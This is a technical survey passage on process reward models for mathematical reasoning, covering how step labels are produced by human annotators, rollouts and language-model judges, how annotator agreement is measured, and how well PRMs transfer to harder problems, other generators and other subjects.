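Labelling every step makes each solution more useful for training, but on MATH500, labelling more solutions up to the first error can work about as well. On AIME, full labelling does better than the first cut version by one problem and the second by two.

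The test favours full labelling because Yang and colleagues rank solutions by the score of the last step alone. Cutting at the first error removes nearly every last step with a wrong answer, so the cut training data contains few examples of the failures the PRM must later reject. The PRM trained on this data still came close to the one trained on full labels, which suggests that labels on recoveries add little when the task is to pick a finished answer. The experiment doesn't test whether those labels help a PRM judge individual steps.

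Rollouts work poorly for labelling solutions that contain self-correction, because completers correct themselves too. Yang and colleagues found that two completers gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps, and agreed less often on longer solutions. Labelling about a million steps with rollouts took roughly 23,000 GPU hours. Of two PRMs trained on the same solutions, the one trained with o1's labels picked a correct answer from 64 candidates on 78.6% of MATH500 problems, and the one trained with rollout labels did so on 76.0%.

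### Scores that can recover

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) builds recovery into the PRM. After each step, the reasoning is either valid, with no unresolved error, or invalid. For step t, the model predicts a *break* probability αₜ, the chance that the step makes valid reasoning invalid, and a *repair* probability βₜ, the chance that it makes invalid reasoning valid again. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

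$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

In another version of the pen solution, there is no aside and the solver corrects the subtraction. Suppose the reasoning is valid with probability 0.96 before the mistake. The break and repair probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Break | Repair | Valid | Valid, if repair is always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20 − 12 = 9" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
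| "Ana gets 9 dollars back" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| "Wait, 20 − 12 is 8" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| "Ana gets 8 dollars back" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.08 |

With the repair probability fixed at zero, an early error keeps the score low to the end, as in *Linking Process to Outcome*.

The method needs training examples of repair, but its step labels come from a fifth of PRM800K, where labelling stops at the first error. The model therefore learns about repair mainly from a second dataset that records only whether each solution's final answer is right. When the model predicts that the reasoning has become invalid but the answer is right, training can raise the repair probability of a later step or lower the break probability of the earlier one. The right answer doesn't show which adjustment is correct, and neither is correct if the error was harmless and the solver never fixed it.

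The researchers checked what the model had learned against about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps labelled by the language model Qwen3-32B. They used these labels because public data contained so few steps after an error. Repair scores were generally higher for pairs labelled as a recovery than for pairs labelled as a persisting error.

The PRM guided search well. With a 4-billion-parameter model and the widest search tested, it reached 79.8% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM. As a reward in reinforcement learning, it produced a generator that averaged 65.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.3% using Qwen's PRM and 63.0% using outcome rewards alone. In best-of-N the two PRMs were nearly equal, at 74.4% and 74.1%. On ProcessBench the new PRM scored 65.8, below Qwen's 70.5, though Qwen's was trained on far more step-labelled data.

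Holding the repair probability at zero lowered search accuracy by 3.3 points and reinforcement-learning accuracy by 2.2. Best-of-N and ProcessBench scores fell by only 0.8 and 1.3 points. ProcessBench tests only whether a model can find the first error, so modeling repair matters little there. Removing the final-answer data lowered search accuracy by 12.5 points, so most of the benefit comes from this additional data.

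The trained model also relies less on passing the state along than the formula suggests. One can rewrite the update as

$$p_t = \beta_t + \kappa_t\, p_{t-1}, \qquad \kappa_t = 1-\alpha_t-\beta_t$$

where κₜ measures how much the previous state matters. For "Ana gets 9 dollars back" in the invented example, κ is 0.90. In the trained model the median is 0.09, so at a typical step the new score barely depends on the old one. The network reads the whole solution so far when it predicts both probabilities, which allows it to reassess the reasoning at each step.

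### How do other datasets mark an abandoned attempt?

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The solutions average 16 sections, each a separate subtask. Human annotators recorded whether each section contained an error, and they marked all the errors, not just the first. They also recorded whether each section switched strategy, whether it was useful in reaching the right answer, and whether it reflected on earlier work and did so correctly.

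Separate labels for correctness, usefulness and changes of strategy suit abandoned attempts. For example, a solver might fail to factor x² + 14x + 36 and turn to the quadratic formula. A DeltaBench annotator could mark the factoring section as correct but not useful, and the next section as a change of strategy. Yang and colleagues' rules would mark both parts correct, since neither contains an error. If the solver had first claimed that 6 × 8 = 36, those rules would mark that step incorrect but label the steps correct again once the solver switched to the formula.

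About 27% of the sections in DeltaBench were not useful, and 67.8% of the reflections did not lead to a right answer. He et al. chose solutions that were likely to contain errors, so these shares are probably higher than in ordinary output. Even so, a labelling rule that treated every "wait" as a recovery would often reward reflections that don't lead to a right answer.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) scores each step of a model's private reasoning by how useful it is for producing a correct and coherent final response, which the scorer is given. The failed factoring would presumably score low because the response doesn't use it, although OpenAI's labellers could rate the same attempt Great.

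*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of leading models' solutions to very hard, open-ended problems, labels every step but is stricter about errors. A step is incorrect if it contains a mistake or derives from an earlier one. The benchmark explicitly rejects "error carried forward" marking, the exam practice of giving credit for valid work based on a wrong intermediate result, so "Ana gets 9 dollars back" is incorrect. Unlike DeepMind's rule, however, this one allows a correct step after an error. If the solver wrote "20 − 12 = 8" after the false aside, the subtraction could still count as correct because it neither contains a mistake nor derives from one.

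## How often do annotators agree, and do automatic labels match theirs?

Two people following the same instructions can label the same step differently. One may have overlooked an error, or the instructions may allow both labels. Researchers measure how often this happens by having several people label the same solutions independently. They can also compare labels from rollouts or a language-model judge with a person's labels in the same way.

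### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of steps that both annotators label the same way. It can be high even if the annotators ignore the content. Suppose two annotators each label 73% of steps correct, roughly the share in PRM800K, but choose those steps at random. They will both say "correct" for 0.73 × 0.73 = 53.3% of steps and "incorrect" for 0.27 × 0.27 = 7.3%, so they will agree on 60.6% by chance.

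Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators agree on 75% of steps and would agree on 60.6% by chance, kappa is (0.75 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) = 0.37.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. With 90% raw agreement, kappa is 0.80 if both annotators call half of the steps correct, but only 0.44 if both call 90% of them correct. Readers therefore need to know the label balance to interpret raw agreement, and should be careful when comparing kappas from datasets with different balances.

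### Agreement among DeepMind's annotators

Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators on solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to label at least three out of four correctly, and 21 of them joined the pool. Such a short test lets many weak annotators through. Someone who finds the right step 60% of the time would have a 48% chance of passing.

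The team therefore checked the annotators again during the work by having a fifth of the training problems labelled twice. It removed every annotator who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time, which affected four of the 21 annotators and 21% of the labels.

The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. Kappa is almost as high as raw agreement because annotators choose among all the steps of a solution, so they seldom pick the same one by chance. The researchers used the same doubly labelled problems to remove annotators and to measure agreement, which makes both figures too high. They expect the effect to be small because most annotators had either clearly high or clearly low agreement.

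Agreement was much weaker when annotators judged whether solutions with right answers were entirely free of errors. Raw agreement was still 87%, but kappa was only 0.34. From these figures, the agreement expected by chance was about 80%, which is high because most of the solutions were sound. The subtler errors in such solutions may not explain the whole drop in kappa, because the tasks also differed: one gave annotators many choices and the other gave them two.

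Annotators can agree on most solutions but hardly more often than chance would predict, as the trace error rates reported earlier show. The 3.5% rate for solutions chosen by DeepMind's PRM was an average over annotators. The rate was 0.5% if both annotators had to find an error in a right-answer solution and 6.5% if one was enough. The team checked 200 solutions per model, so both annotators rejected 1 solution, only one annotator rejected 12, and both accepted the other 187. Raw agreement is 94%, but kappa is about 0.11 if each annotator rejected seven solutions.

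For solutions the ORM chose, the average was 4.4% and the range was 0.6% to 8.3%. The two reward models differ by less than two solutions in 200, which is far smaller than the disagreement between annotators, so the difference is no real evidence that the PRM chose better reasoning than the ORM.

### OpenAI's control questions

Lightman and colleagues compared labellers' labels with researchers' labels, not with each other's. Researchers marked which steps in a set of control questions could reasonably be labelled incorrect. Before starting phase 2, every labeller had to work through 30 of these questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time.

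A test of this length is much harder to pass by luck. If each question counts as either right or wrong, a labeller who gets 60% of questions right on average would have only about a 4% chance of passing.

In each of the ten rounds of phase 2, the team mixed 10 to 20 further control problems into the ordinary work. It removed labellers whose quality had dropped too far and used the results to prepare teaching material about common mistakes.

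The paper doesn't report a statistic for agreement between labellers. The 75% threshold was an entry requirement, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the finished dataset, which could be well above it. It also can't be converted to a kappa, because the paper doesn't specify whether the 75% refers to steps or to whole solutions.

The control questions tested whether labellers could recognise incorrect steps, but the published description includes no check on whether they could tell a Great step from an Okay one. The instructions gave labellers more freedom in making that distinction, so two labellers could pass every control question and still use the Okay rating quite differently.

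The released data include an identifier for each labeller and flag the screening and control questions, which OpenAI gave to every labeller. Anyone could therefore compute how often labellers chose the same rating for the same step, although the problems selected for quality control may not be typical.

### How ProcessBench settled disputes

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had to complete a tutorial and pass an exam. Even these experts worked more slowly and less reliably when they weren't sure how to solve a competition problem. The team therefore gave them the reference solutions, which OpenAI had withheld from its labellers, but told them to still check the model's solution step by step. Seeing the same reference may make annotators agree more often without making them more accurate.

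Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and then a fifth, until three had given the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution, which happened to about 30% of the solutions.

The table shows how many experts the remaining solutions needed. The rest needed four.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
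| Flawed, three experts enough | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Flawed, five experts needed | 12.1% | 16.2% | 23.1% | 26.6% |
| Flawless, three experts enough | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Flawless, five experts needed | 0.5% | 3.4% | 5.9% | 6.2% |

Annotators disagree more on harder problems, and far more on flawed solutions than on flawless ones. This is partly because two experts can agree that a solution is wrong but name different steps, while experts who find no error all give the same answer.

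Every retained solution has exactly three votes for its label. About 87% of all votes on flawed GSM8K solutions match the final label, compared with 79% on flawed Omni-MATH solutions. These figures would be lower if they included the discarded solutions. The first three experts agreed on about two thirds of the retained solutions, or slightly less than half of all the solutions they labelled.

The rule discards a solution only if the five experts give at least three different answers, because if they give only two, one of those must get at least three votes. For more than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, only three of the five experts chose the label. A PRM gets no credit for picking the same step as one of the two outvoted experts.

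Experts can agree on a wrong label. The team also discarded solutions whose final answer was wrong even though the experts had agreed that every step was correct. These made up less than 1% of solutions and were mostly for Olympiad-level problems. In each case, either the reference answer was wrong or the experts who agreed had all missed an error. Comparing final answers can't reveal a missed error in a solution whose final answer is correct.

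### Do rollout labels match human ones?

*Math-Shepherd* compared its automatic hard labels with manual labels for 160 steps from GSM8K training problems. With four rollouts per step from LLaMA2-70B, 86% of the hard labels matched the manual ones. With LLaMA2-13B, 85.0% matched.

Two older automatic methods did worse on the same comparison. One labels a step correct if a language model judges that some step of a reference solution entails it, and it reached 61.3% or 75.6%, depending on the model. The other looks for matching numbers in the reference solutions and reached 75.0%. Both can reject a valid step that uses a different approach from the reference solutions, whereas labeling by rollouts requires only the final answer.

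With 160 steps, the margin of error is about plus or minus five percentage points, so the test can't distinguish 85% from 86%. It also doesn't cover the labels in the published dataset, which came from a different completer with twice as many rollouts and are mostly for solutions to the harder MATH problems. Even at 86% accuracy per step, only about 40% of six-step solutions would have every label correct if errors were independent.

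In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a second completer could make labels more accurate. In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133, and the solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues with these factors and gets a wrong answer. A strong one gets non-whole numbers from them, tries 19 × 7 instead and reaches the right answer, 205. The strong completer's success would give the wrong factorisation a positive label. A weak completer, however, may fail from a correct step, so a label on which both agree is more likely to be right.

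The team sampled 50 problems from PRM800K, ran eight rollouts per step and compared the hard labels with the human ones. The last column below is not in the paper, but follows from its figures. When two completers give different yes-or-no labels, exactly one of them is right. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and c is the accuracy of the labels on which they agree, the share of steps on which they agree is

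$$A = \frac{a_1 + a_2 - 1}{2c - 1}$$

| Completers | Accuracy of each | Accuracy where they agree | Steps on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B | 78.2%, 80.1% | 82.3% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B | 83.4%, 84.7% | 85.6% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2%, 83.4% | 94.1% | 70% |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 80.1%, 83.4% | 95.2% | 70% |

The two weak completers are both wrong on about 16% of steps and the two strong ones on about 14%, but a weak and a strong completer are both wrong on only 3% to 4%. Similar completers make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct. Keeping only the steps on which a weak and a strong completer agree gives much better labels but discards about 30% of the steps, which probably include many correct steps on hard problems and many errors that a strong model can repair.

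These accuracies are less impressive given how many steps are correct to begin with. *Athena* reports that 76% of the labels in PRM800K are positive, 12% neutral and 12% negative, so OpenAI's published figure of 73.1% "correct" steps seems to count only the positive ratings. If neutral steps also count as correct, a program that labelled every step "correct" would be right 88% of the time, more often than any single completer in the table.

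Qwen2.5-72B's 83.4% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.21 if the human annotators and the completer both label 88% of steps as correct, and 0.54 if both label 76% as correct. The 50 sampled problems may have a different balance, so neither kappa is a measurement, but the treatment of neutral steps clearly matters. Sampling probably matters too, since in the study of noise-aware learning discussed earlier, only 61% to 67% of the uncorrected hard labels matched human ones on part of PRM800K's test set.

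### Checking labels that already exist

People can review existing labels faster than they can label from scratch. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) used this kind of review for a PRM that scores the reasoning behind software tests. The step labels came from rollouts, and the main rule compared the success rate after a step with the rate before it. The researchers reviewed 450 labels from 150 examples and changed 46 (10.2%).

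This may underestimate the disagreement, because a reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it without working out the answer. Independent labelling would be a stricter test.

*VersaPRM* reports a manual check of labels from a language-model judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which could see the reference answer. The researchers agreed with the judge on 83% of the solutions it had marked error-free and 70% of those it had marked as containing an error. The training data contain two solutions with errors for every one without, so if these rates apply throughout, the judge and a human reviewer would agree on about 74% of solutions. The paper calls this accuracy comparable to PRM800K's. The comparison is hard to verify because OpenAI published its 75% entry requirement for annotators but no accuracy for the final labels.

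For PRMBench, Song and colleagues had five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent qualifications check a tenth of the solutions that GPT-4o had altered. The volunteers answered yes or no to whether each altered solution was a plausible attempt containing the intended kind of error, and to whether it differed in substance from the original. Over 92% of the checked solutions passed on the first question and over 98% on the second.

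The volunteers judged each altered solution as a whole, so a solution could pass even if one of its step labels was wrong. In one published example, the task is to calculate a product of sines, but steps 8 to 13 use the formula for a sum. Step 14 is a correct remark that this doesn't help to compute the product. The benchmark labels step 14 as an error, even though its own explanation places the error in steps 8 to 13.

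In a separate, more demanding test, three volunteers labelled the steps of 450 solutions themselves and scored 83.8 on the benchmark's 100-point scale. Each volunteer worked on different categories of error, so the test measures how closely people reproduce the benchmark's labels but not how closely they agree with one another. The score may fall short of 100 because the volunteers made errors or because some of the benchmark's labels are wrong or debatable.

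### Carelessness or an unclear definition?

Adding annotators reduces errors from oversight, but it doesn't resolve ambiguity in the instructions. Suppose each annotator independently overlooks an error 10% of the time. A majority of three will miss it 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five 0.9%. Now suppose all annotators are careful, but 60% read the instructions in a way that makes the step wrong and 40% in a way that makes it acceptable. A majority of three will call it wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68%. Adding votes makes the label more likely to follow the more common reading, which may not be the one the designers intended.

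Annotators' carelessness or lack of skill seems to have been the main problem in DeepMind's training data. Uesato and colleagues inspected the disputed solutions and found that the annotators with low agreement had typically made errors. Disagreement was also concentrated among a few annotators, so removing them was sensible.

Other disputes come from uncertainty about what counts as a mistake, rather than from individual annotators. In one of the printed GSM8K solutions, Julia's boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows. The model writes that "for every 10 feet, the boat was taking in 2/10 = 0.2 liters", and an annotator marked this as the first mistake. Another reader might excuse it as a slip for "every foot", since 0.2 litres per foot is right. That reader would instead mark the next line, which turns the figure into 0.2 litres per second. Both would reject the solution,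 but they would label the first line differently. The dispute over the blank line in the fish-counting solution shows the same uncertainty.

Comparing agreement across types of step can help separate the two causes. If the same raters agree on one type but not on another, general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. *PRO-Step* (2026) makes this comparison for a PRM that scores systems which search for documents before answering. The researchers labelled 50 solutions using the same criteria as the language-model judge, QwQ-32B, and agreed with it on 84% of steps.

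*PRO-Step* reports an overall kappa of 0.61, which a common convention counts as barely "substantial" agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for those that run a search, and only 0.12 for those that contain intermediate reasoning. The researchers attribute the low agreement on reasoning steps to the criterion used, which asks whether the step provides "new useful information".

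Their explanation is plausible, because OpenAI's labellers faced a similar question when they had to separate Great steps from Okay ones. But reasoning steps make up only 0.4% of the preferred and 4.2% of the rejected steps in this system's training data, so the 0.12 may be based on few examples. If a larger sample confirmed it, the researchers would need to define "new and useful" before collecting more labels.

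## Do the labels carry over to harder problems, other models and other subjects?

Most of the labels described so far come from school and competition mathematics, and each dataset's solutions come from only a few generators. People will also use PRMs on harder problems, solutions written in unfamiliar styles, and questions outside mathematics. How well a PRM performs on these depends partly on where its labels came from.

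### Four label sources, from easy problems to hard ones

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of labels: Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, their own rollout labels, a judge's labels, and PRM800K's human labels. The table shows each PRM's F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench, from grade-school problems on the left to Olympiad-level ones on the right.

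| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen's rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels scored highest on GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH it scored less than half as high as the PRM trained on human labels. From MATH to Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on human labels lost 29% of its F1 score, compared with 27% for the one trained on judge labels, 58% for the one trained on Qwen's rollout labels and 76% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd. The human labels come from PRM800K, which contains only MATH problems, so they carried over to harder problems fairly well.

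The two rollout-trained PRMs failed on Omni-MATH in different ways. The one trained on Math-Shepherd accepted 95.0% of flawless solutions but located only 4.0% of errors, so it approved almost everything. The one trained on Qwen's rollouts accepted only 54.4% of flawless solutions and located 12.1% of errors. The false negatives that rollouts produce on hard problems plausibly explain why it rejected so many flawless solutions.

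The small PRM trained on judge labels also scored almost 15 points lower on ProcessBench than the judge that produced them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 61.2.

Only one pair of rows isolates the effect of the labels, because the judge and Qwen's rollouts labelled the same 860,000 solutions. Switching from rollouts to the judge lowered the score by 13.1 points on GSM8K but raised it by 20.0 on OlympiadBench and 16.3 on Omni-MATH.

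PRM800K differs in much more than its labels, and any of the differences could explain its ten-point lead over the judge's labels. Its solutions come from GPT-4, and OpenAI chose most of them because an earlier PRM had wrongly rated them highly. Its labels also mark the first error a person found, which is what ProcessBench tests. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the lead, because Zhang and colleagues count 264,000 samples in PRM800K and 440,000 in Math-Shepherd. These counts may not be comparable, though, since PRM800K has only about 75,000 solutions and the figure of 264,000 presumably counts alternative steps separately.

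### Why best-of-8 gives a different order

When the same PRMs chose among eight solutions, the order of the top three was reversed. The PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels scored highest, followed by those trained on the judge's labels, PRM800K's and Math-Shepherd's. The four scores ranged only from 64.3% to 65.9%, all below majority voting's 66.2%.

This is partly because best-of-N doesn't penalise a PRM for tolerating harmless errors. A PRM may also do better when the test candidates come from a model related to the ones that wrote its training solutions. The judge and Qwen's rollouts labelled solutions from Qwen2-Math models, and the test candidates came from a Qwen2.5-Math model. PRM800K and Math-Shepherd contain solutions from unrelated generators, and the PRMs trained on them took the last two places.

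The order is also fragile. Summed over the seven benchmarks, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts leads the one trained on PRM800K by 7.0 points, and 4.8 of these come from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. Results for the PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd and PRM800K are available under other conditions as well:

| Test | Math-Shepherd | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 | 28.9 | 56.5 |
| Best-of-8, 7B generator | 64.3 | 64.9 |
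| Best-of-8, 72B generator | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| Best-of-64, 7B generator | 54.9 | 55.2 |

One PRM is almost twice as good as the other at finding errors, yet best-of-N hardly distinguishes them.

Qwen's 72-billion-parameter ORM, which gives a single score to a whole solution, averaged 68.9% in best-of-8, compared with 69.3% for the team's PRM of the same size. In best-of-64 the ORM was ahead, with 60.5% against 59.2%. On ProcessBench, where the team had the ORM score partial solutions, it reached 38.9 and the PRM reached 78.3. These results give little reason to collect step labels if the aim is only to pick a final answer, but a much stronger reason if the aim is to find where a solution went wrong.

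### Which score should rank a solution?

In theory, the last step's score should suit PRMs trained on rollout labels, and the product or minimum of all step scores should suit those trained on human or judge labels. With rollout labels, a low minimum may only mean that the solution was unpromising at some step, but not wrong.

Suppose a rollout-trained PRM gives two solutions to the same problem these invented scores:

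| Solution | Scores after steps 1 to 4 | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, unpromising start | 0.50, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer, promising start | 0.80, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Ranking by the product or the minimum of the step scores selects the wrong solution, while ranking by the last score selects the right one. This can happen only because the PRM is imperfect. A perfect value model would give a wrong final answer a score of 0, so the product and minimum would also be 0.

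If each score instead estimates whether that step is correct, the last score can be high even when the solution is wrong. In the pen problem, a PRM might give "20 − 12 = 9" a score of 0.10 and "Ana gets 9 dollars back" a score of 0.90, because the last line follows from the one before it. The product and the minimum of the scores would still be low because of the false subtraction.

Zhang and colleagues report that their tests followed this pattern, but their detailed results only partly support it. The table shows average best-of-8 accuracy for four rollout-trained PRMs and one trained on human labels. The two RLHFlow models are open PRMs that follow Math-Shepherd's method.

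| PRM | 7B generator: last / product / minimum | 72B generator: last / product / minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's own | 64.1 / 64.2 / 64.5 | 68.0 / 68.1 / 68.0 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral version | 63.9 / 64.2 / 63.4 | 66.6 / 69.4 / 67.5 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek version | 63.1 / 64.9 / 63.5 | 67.5 / 69.3 / 67.8 |
| Qwen, trained on Math-Shepherd | 65.4 / 64.3 / 64.9 | 69.3 / 69.5 / 69.4 |
| Qwen, trained on PRM800K | 64.7 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 68.6 / 69.4 / 69.2 |

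Among the rollout-trained PRMs, the last score is best in only one of eight comparisons. Much of its weakness comes from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On that set, with the larger generator, the Mistral version of RLHFlow's PRM scored 67.1% using the last step's score and 83.4% using the product of the step scores. Without MMLU STEM, the last score is best for three of the four rollout-trained PRMs with the smaller generator, though only narrowly for one of them. The argument for using the last score is sound, but the product seems a safer default for mixed question types.

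### Earlier evidence from fresh exams and ORMs

In an early test of transfer, Lightman and colleagues used questions from recent American exams, published after OpenAI had assembled its pretraining data. The questions came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which cover first-year university material, and from the AMC 10 and 12, which are school mathematics competitions. Each reward model chose among 100 solutions per question.

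| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM beat the ORM on every exam, including the two science exams, although its step labels covered only mathematics. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. The PRM's lead over the ORM was smallest on the AMC questions, which most resemble the competition-style problems in MATH. These differences are rough because each exam had so few questions. A four-point lead on the AMC is three or four questions. OpenAI's two reward models were also trained on different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Lightman and colleagues claim only that the PRM tolerates "a modest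 amount of distribution shift".

DeepMind's ORM agreed better with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. This ability to judge steps seems to carry over only weakly to harder problems. Qwen's ORM scored 43.5 on ProcessBench's GSM8K problems, where it rejected more than half of the flawless solutions, and 27.4 on Omni-MATH. That still beats several PRMs trained on rollout labels, so a model can learn something about steps from final answers alone.

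*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) judges steps using reward models trained without step labels, based on how much the reward score changes from the end of one step to the end of the next. This treats a step's progress as evidence of its correctness. It selects the rule and threshold for each model by F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, so the other three parts are the fairer test.

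### Other generators and longer reasoning

A PRM may also lose accuracy when a different model writes the solutions. Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM beat majority voting by 1.4 points when a generator of the same size wrote the solutions. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, the small PRM scored 0.3 points below majority voting, while Qwen's larger PRM scored half a point above. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small PRM may struggle to supervise a much larger generator. A change of language seems to matter less. On three Chinese benchmarks with the smaller generator, the small PRM beat majority voting by 1.6 points.

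Reinforcement learning keeps changing the generator, and as its style moves away from the original, the reward model must extrapolate further from its labels. Pan and colleagues explain that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model is trained on almost none of the texts it will have to score. They add that even a small rewording produces a text that probably wasn't in the training data, which helps explain why scores can change when the meaning doesn't.

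Small error rates also accumulate over long solutions. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and one rejected step is enough to reject a solution, it will reject 18% of flawless ten-step solutions and 64% of flawless fifty-step ones. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, which real ones are not, but accuracy per step must still rise with length to keep the same accuracy per solution.

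*ReasonFlux-PRM* adds a score for the whole text, because long private reasoning branches, repeats itself and corrects earlier mistakes. The method extracts a template of the reasoning's high-level strategy and has a generator follow it to solve the problem several times. The score is high if these attempts succeed, even if the original text contains slips. Reasoning with a sound plan and one arithmetic error could therefore do well on this part of the reward, whereas a first-error label would reject everything from the error onwards.

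### Fourteen subjects and four reward models

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared step labels and answer labels outside mathematics. They used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and biology. They trained four types of reward model:

- an ORM and a PRM that output scores directly
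- a "generative" ORM that writes an analysis of the whole solution before it gives a verdict
- a "generative" PRM that analyses each step in turn, stops at the first error, and then gives a verdict

The ordinary PRM did better than the ordinary ORM in mathematics, where the team trained on PRM800K's human labels. This matches OpenAI's study. Across the 14 subjects, the two performed about equally well. The generative PRM was not competitive, and the generative ORM did best overall. The team also tested the reward models on solutions from several other generators and on questions from specialised science, medical and legal benchmarks.

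Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that step errors accumulate, which they also derive theoretically, and that stopping at the first mistake rejects solutions that later recover. The second is label noise. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labelled the steps in the multi-subject data. When the team simulated label noise in mathematics, the ordinary PRM was particularly sensitive to it, while the generative ORM was barely affected.

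The generative PRM withstood the simulated noise, and its trouble seems to come from how its training data was filtered. The team had another model write analyses and kept only those whose verdicts matched the label for every step up to the first error. An analysis for the generative ORM had to match just one label. If the model agreed with each step label 95% of the time, 77% of analyses would survive for five-step solutions, but only 36% for twenty-step solutions. The surviving data would contain too few long solutions, and the team did find a severe shift in length. It kept 171,780 analyses for the generative ORM and 94,156 for the generative PRM. In mathematics the numbers were nearly equal.

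The comparison favors answer labels, because a program can check multiple-choice answers exactly, while the step labels came from a fallible judge. Step labels of this quality added nothing over answer labels for choosing an answer, but careful human step labels in law or medicine might still help.

*VersaPRM* gives more favourable evidence for labels from many subjects. Its team tested four open mathematics PRMs, and two it had trained itself, on 2,059 MMLU-Pro questions spread over the same 14 subjects. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, training a PRM on many subjects significantly improved its choice of answers across them. The two findings are compatible, because a PRM can benefit from labels in the right subject and still do no better than an ORM trained on the same solutions.

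### What counts as correct outside mathematics?

PRMs trained on mathematics labels can fail completely on planning problems. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* tested two such PRMs, both Qwen-based, on two sets of planning problems. The one trained on PRM800K accepted every flawless solution, but located only 0.8% of errors in one set and none in the other. The one trained on Math-Shepherd located about 15% of errors in each set, but accepted at most 1.6% of flawless solutions. Their average F1 scores were 0.8 and 1.5 out of 100, respectively.

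*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* tested transfer in the opposite direction, from symbolic logic to mathematics. It labels a step correct if what comes before the step supports it. ProcessBench scores rose steadily as the training data grew from 5,000 to 20,000 examples, but they stayed low, and the paper calls the transferred signal "weak but nontrivial". Even strong models are worse at locating the first unsupported step than at judging individual steps. On 100 of the paper's logic solutions, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in 82.5% of solutions. For GPT-4o, the figures were 47.9% and 16.0%.

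For programming, *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) defines a step as an action or decision that a model might take while generating a solution, which need not be a statement that is true or false. It uses more than one language model to label the steps' correctness, to reduce the noise from any single labeller. A sensible decision can still lead to a program that fails, so these labels may be closer to OpenAI's "correct and reasonable" than to mathematical validity.

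For problems with images, Li and colleagues studied training labels that still use rollouts to define a correct step. These labels don't record whether a failure came from misreading the picture or from bad reasoning afterwards. The researchers evaluated their PRMs on VisualProcessBench, in which people labelled individual steps of problems from five sources, so the test doesn't depend on the rollouts.

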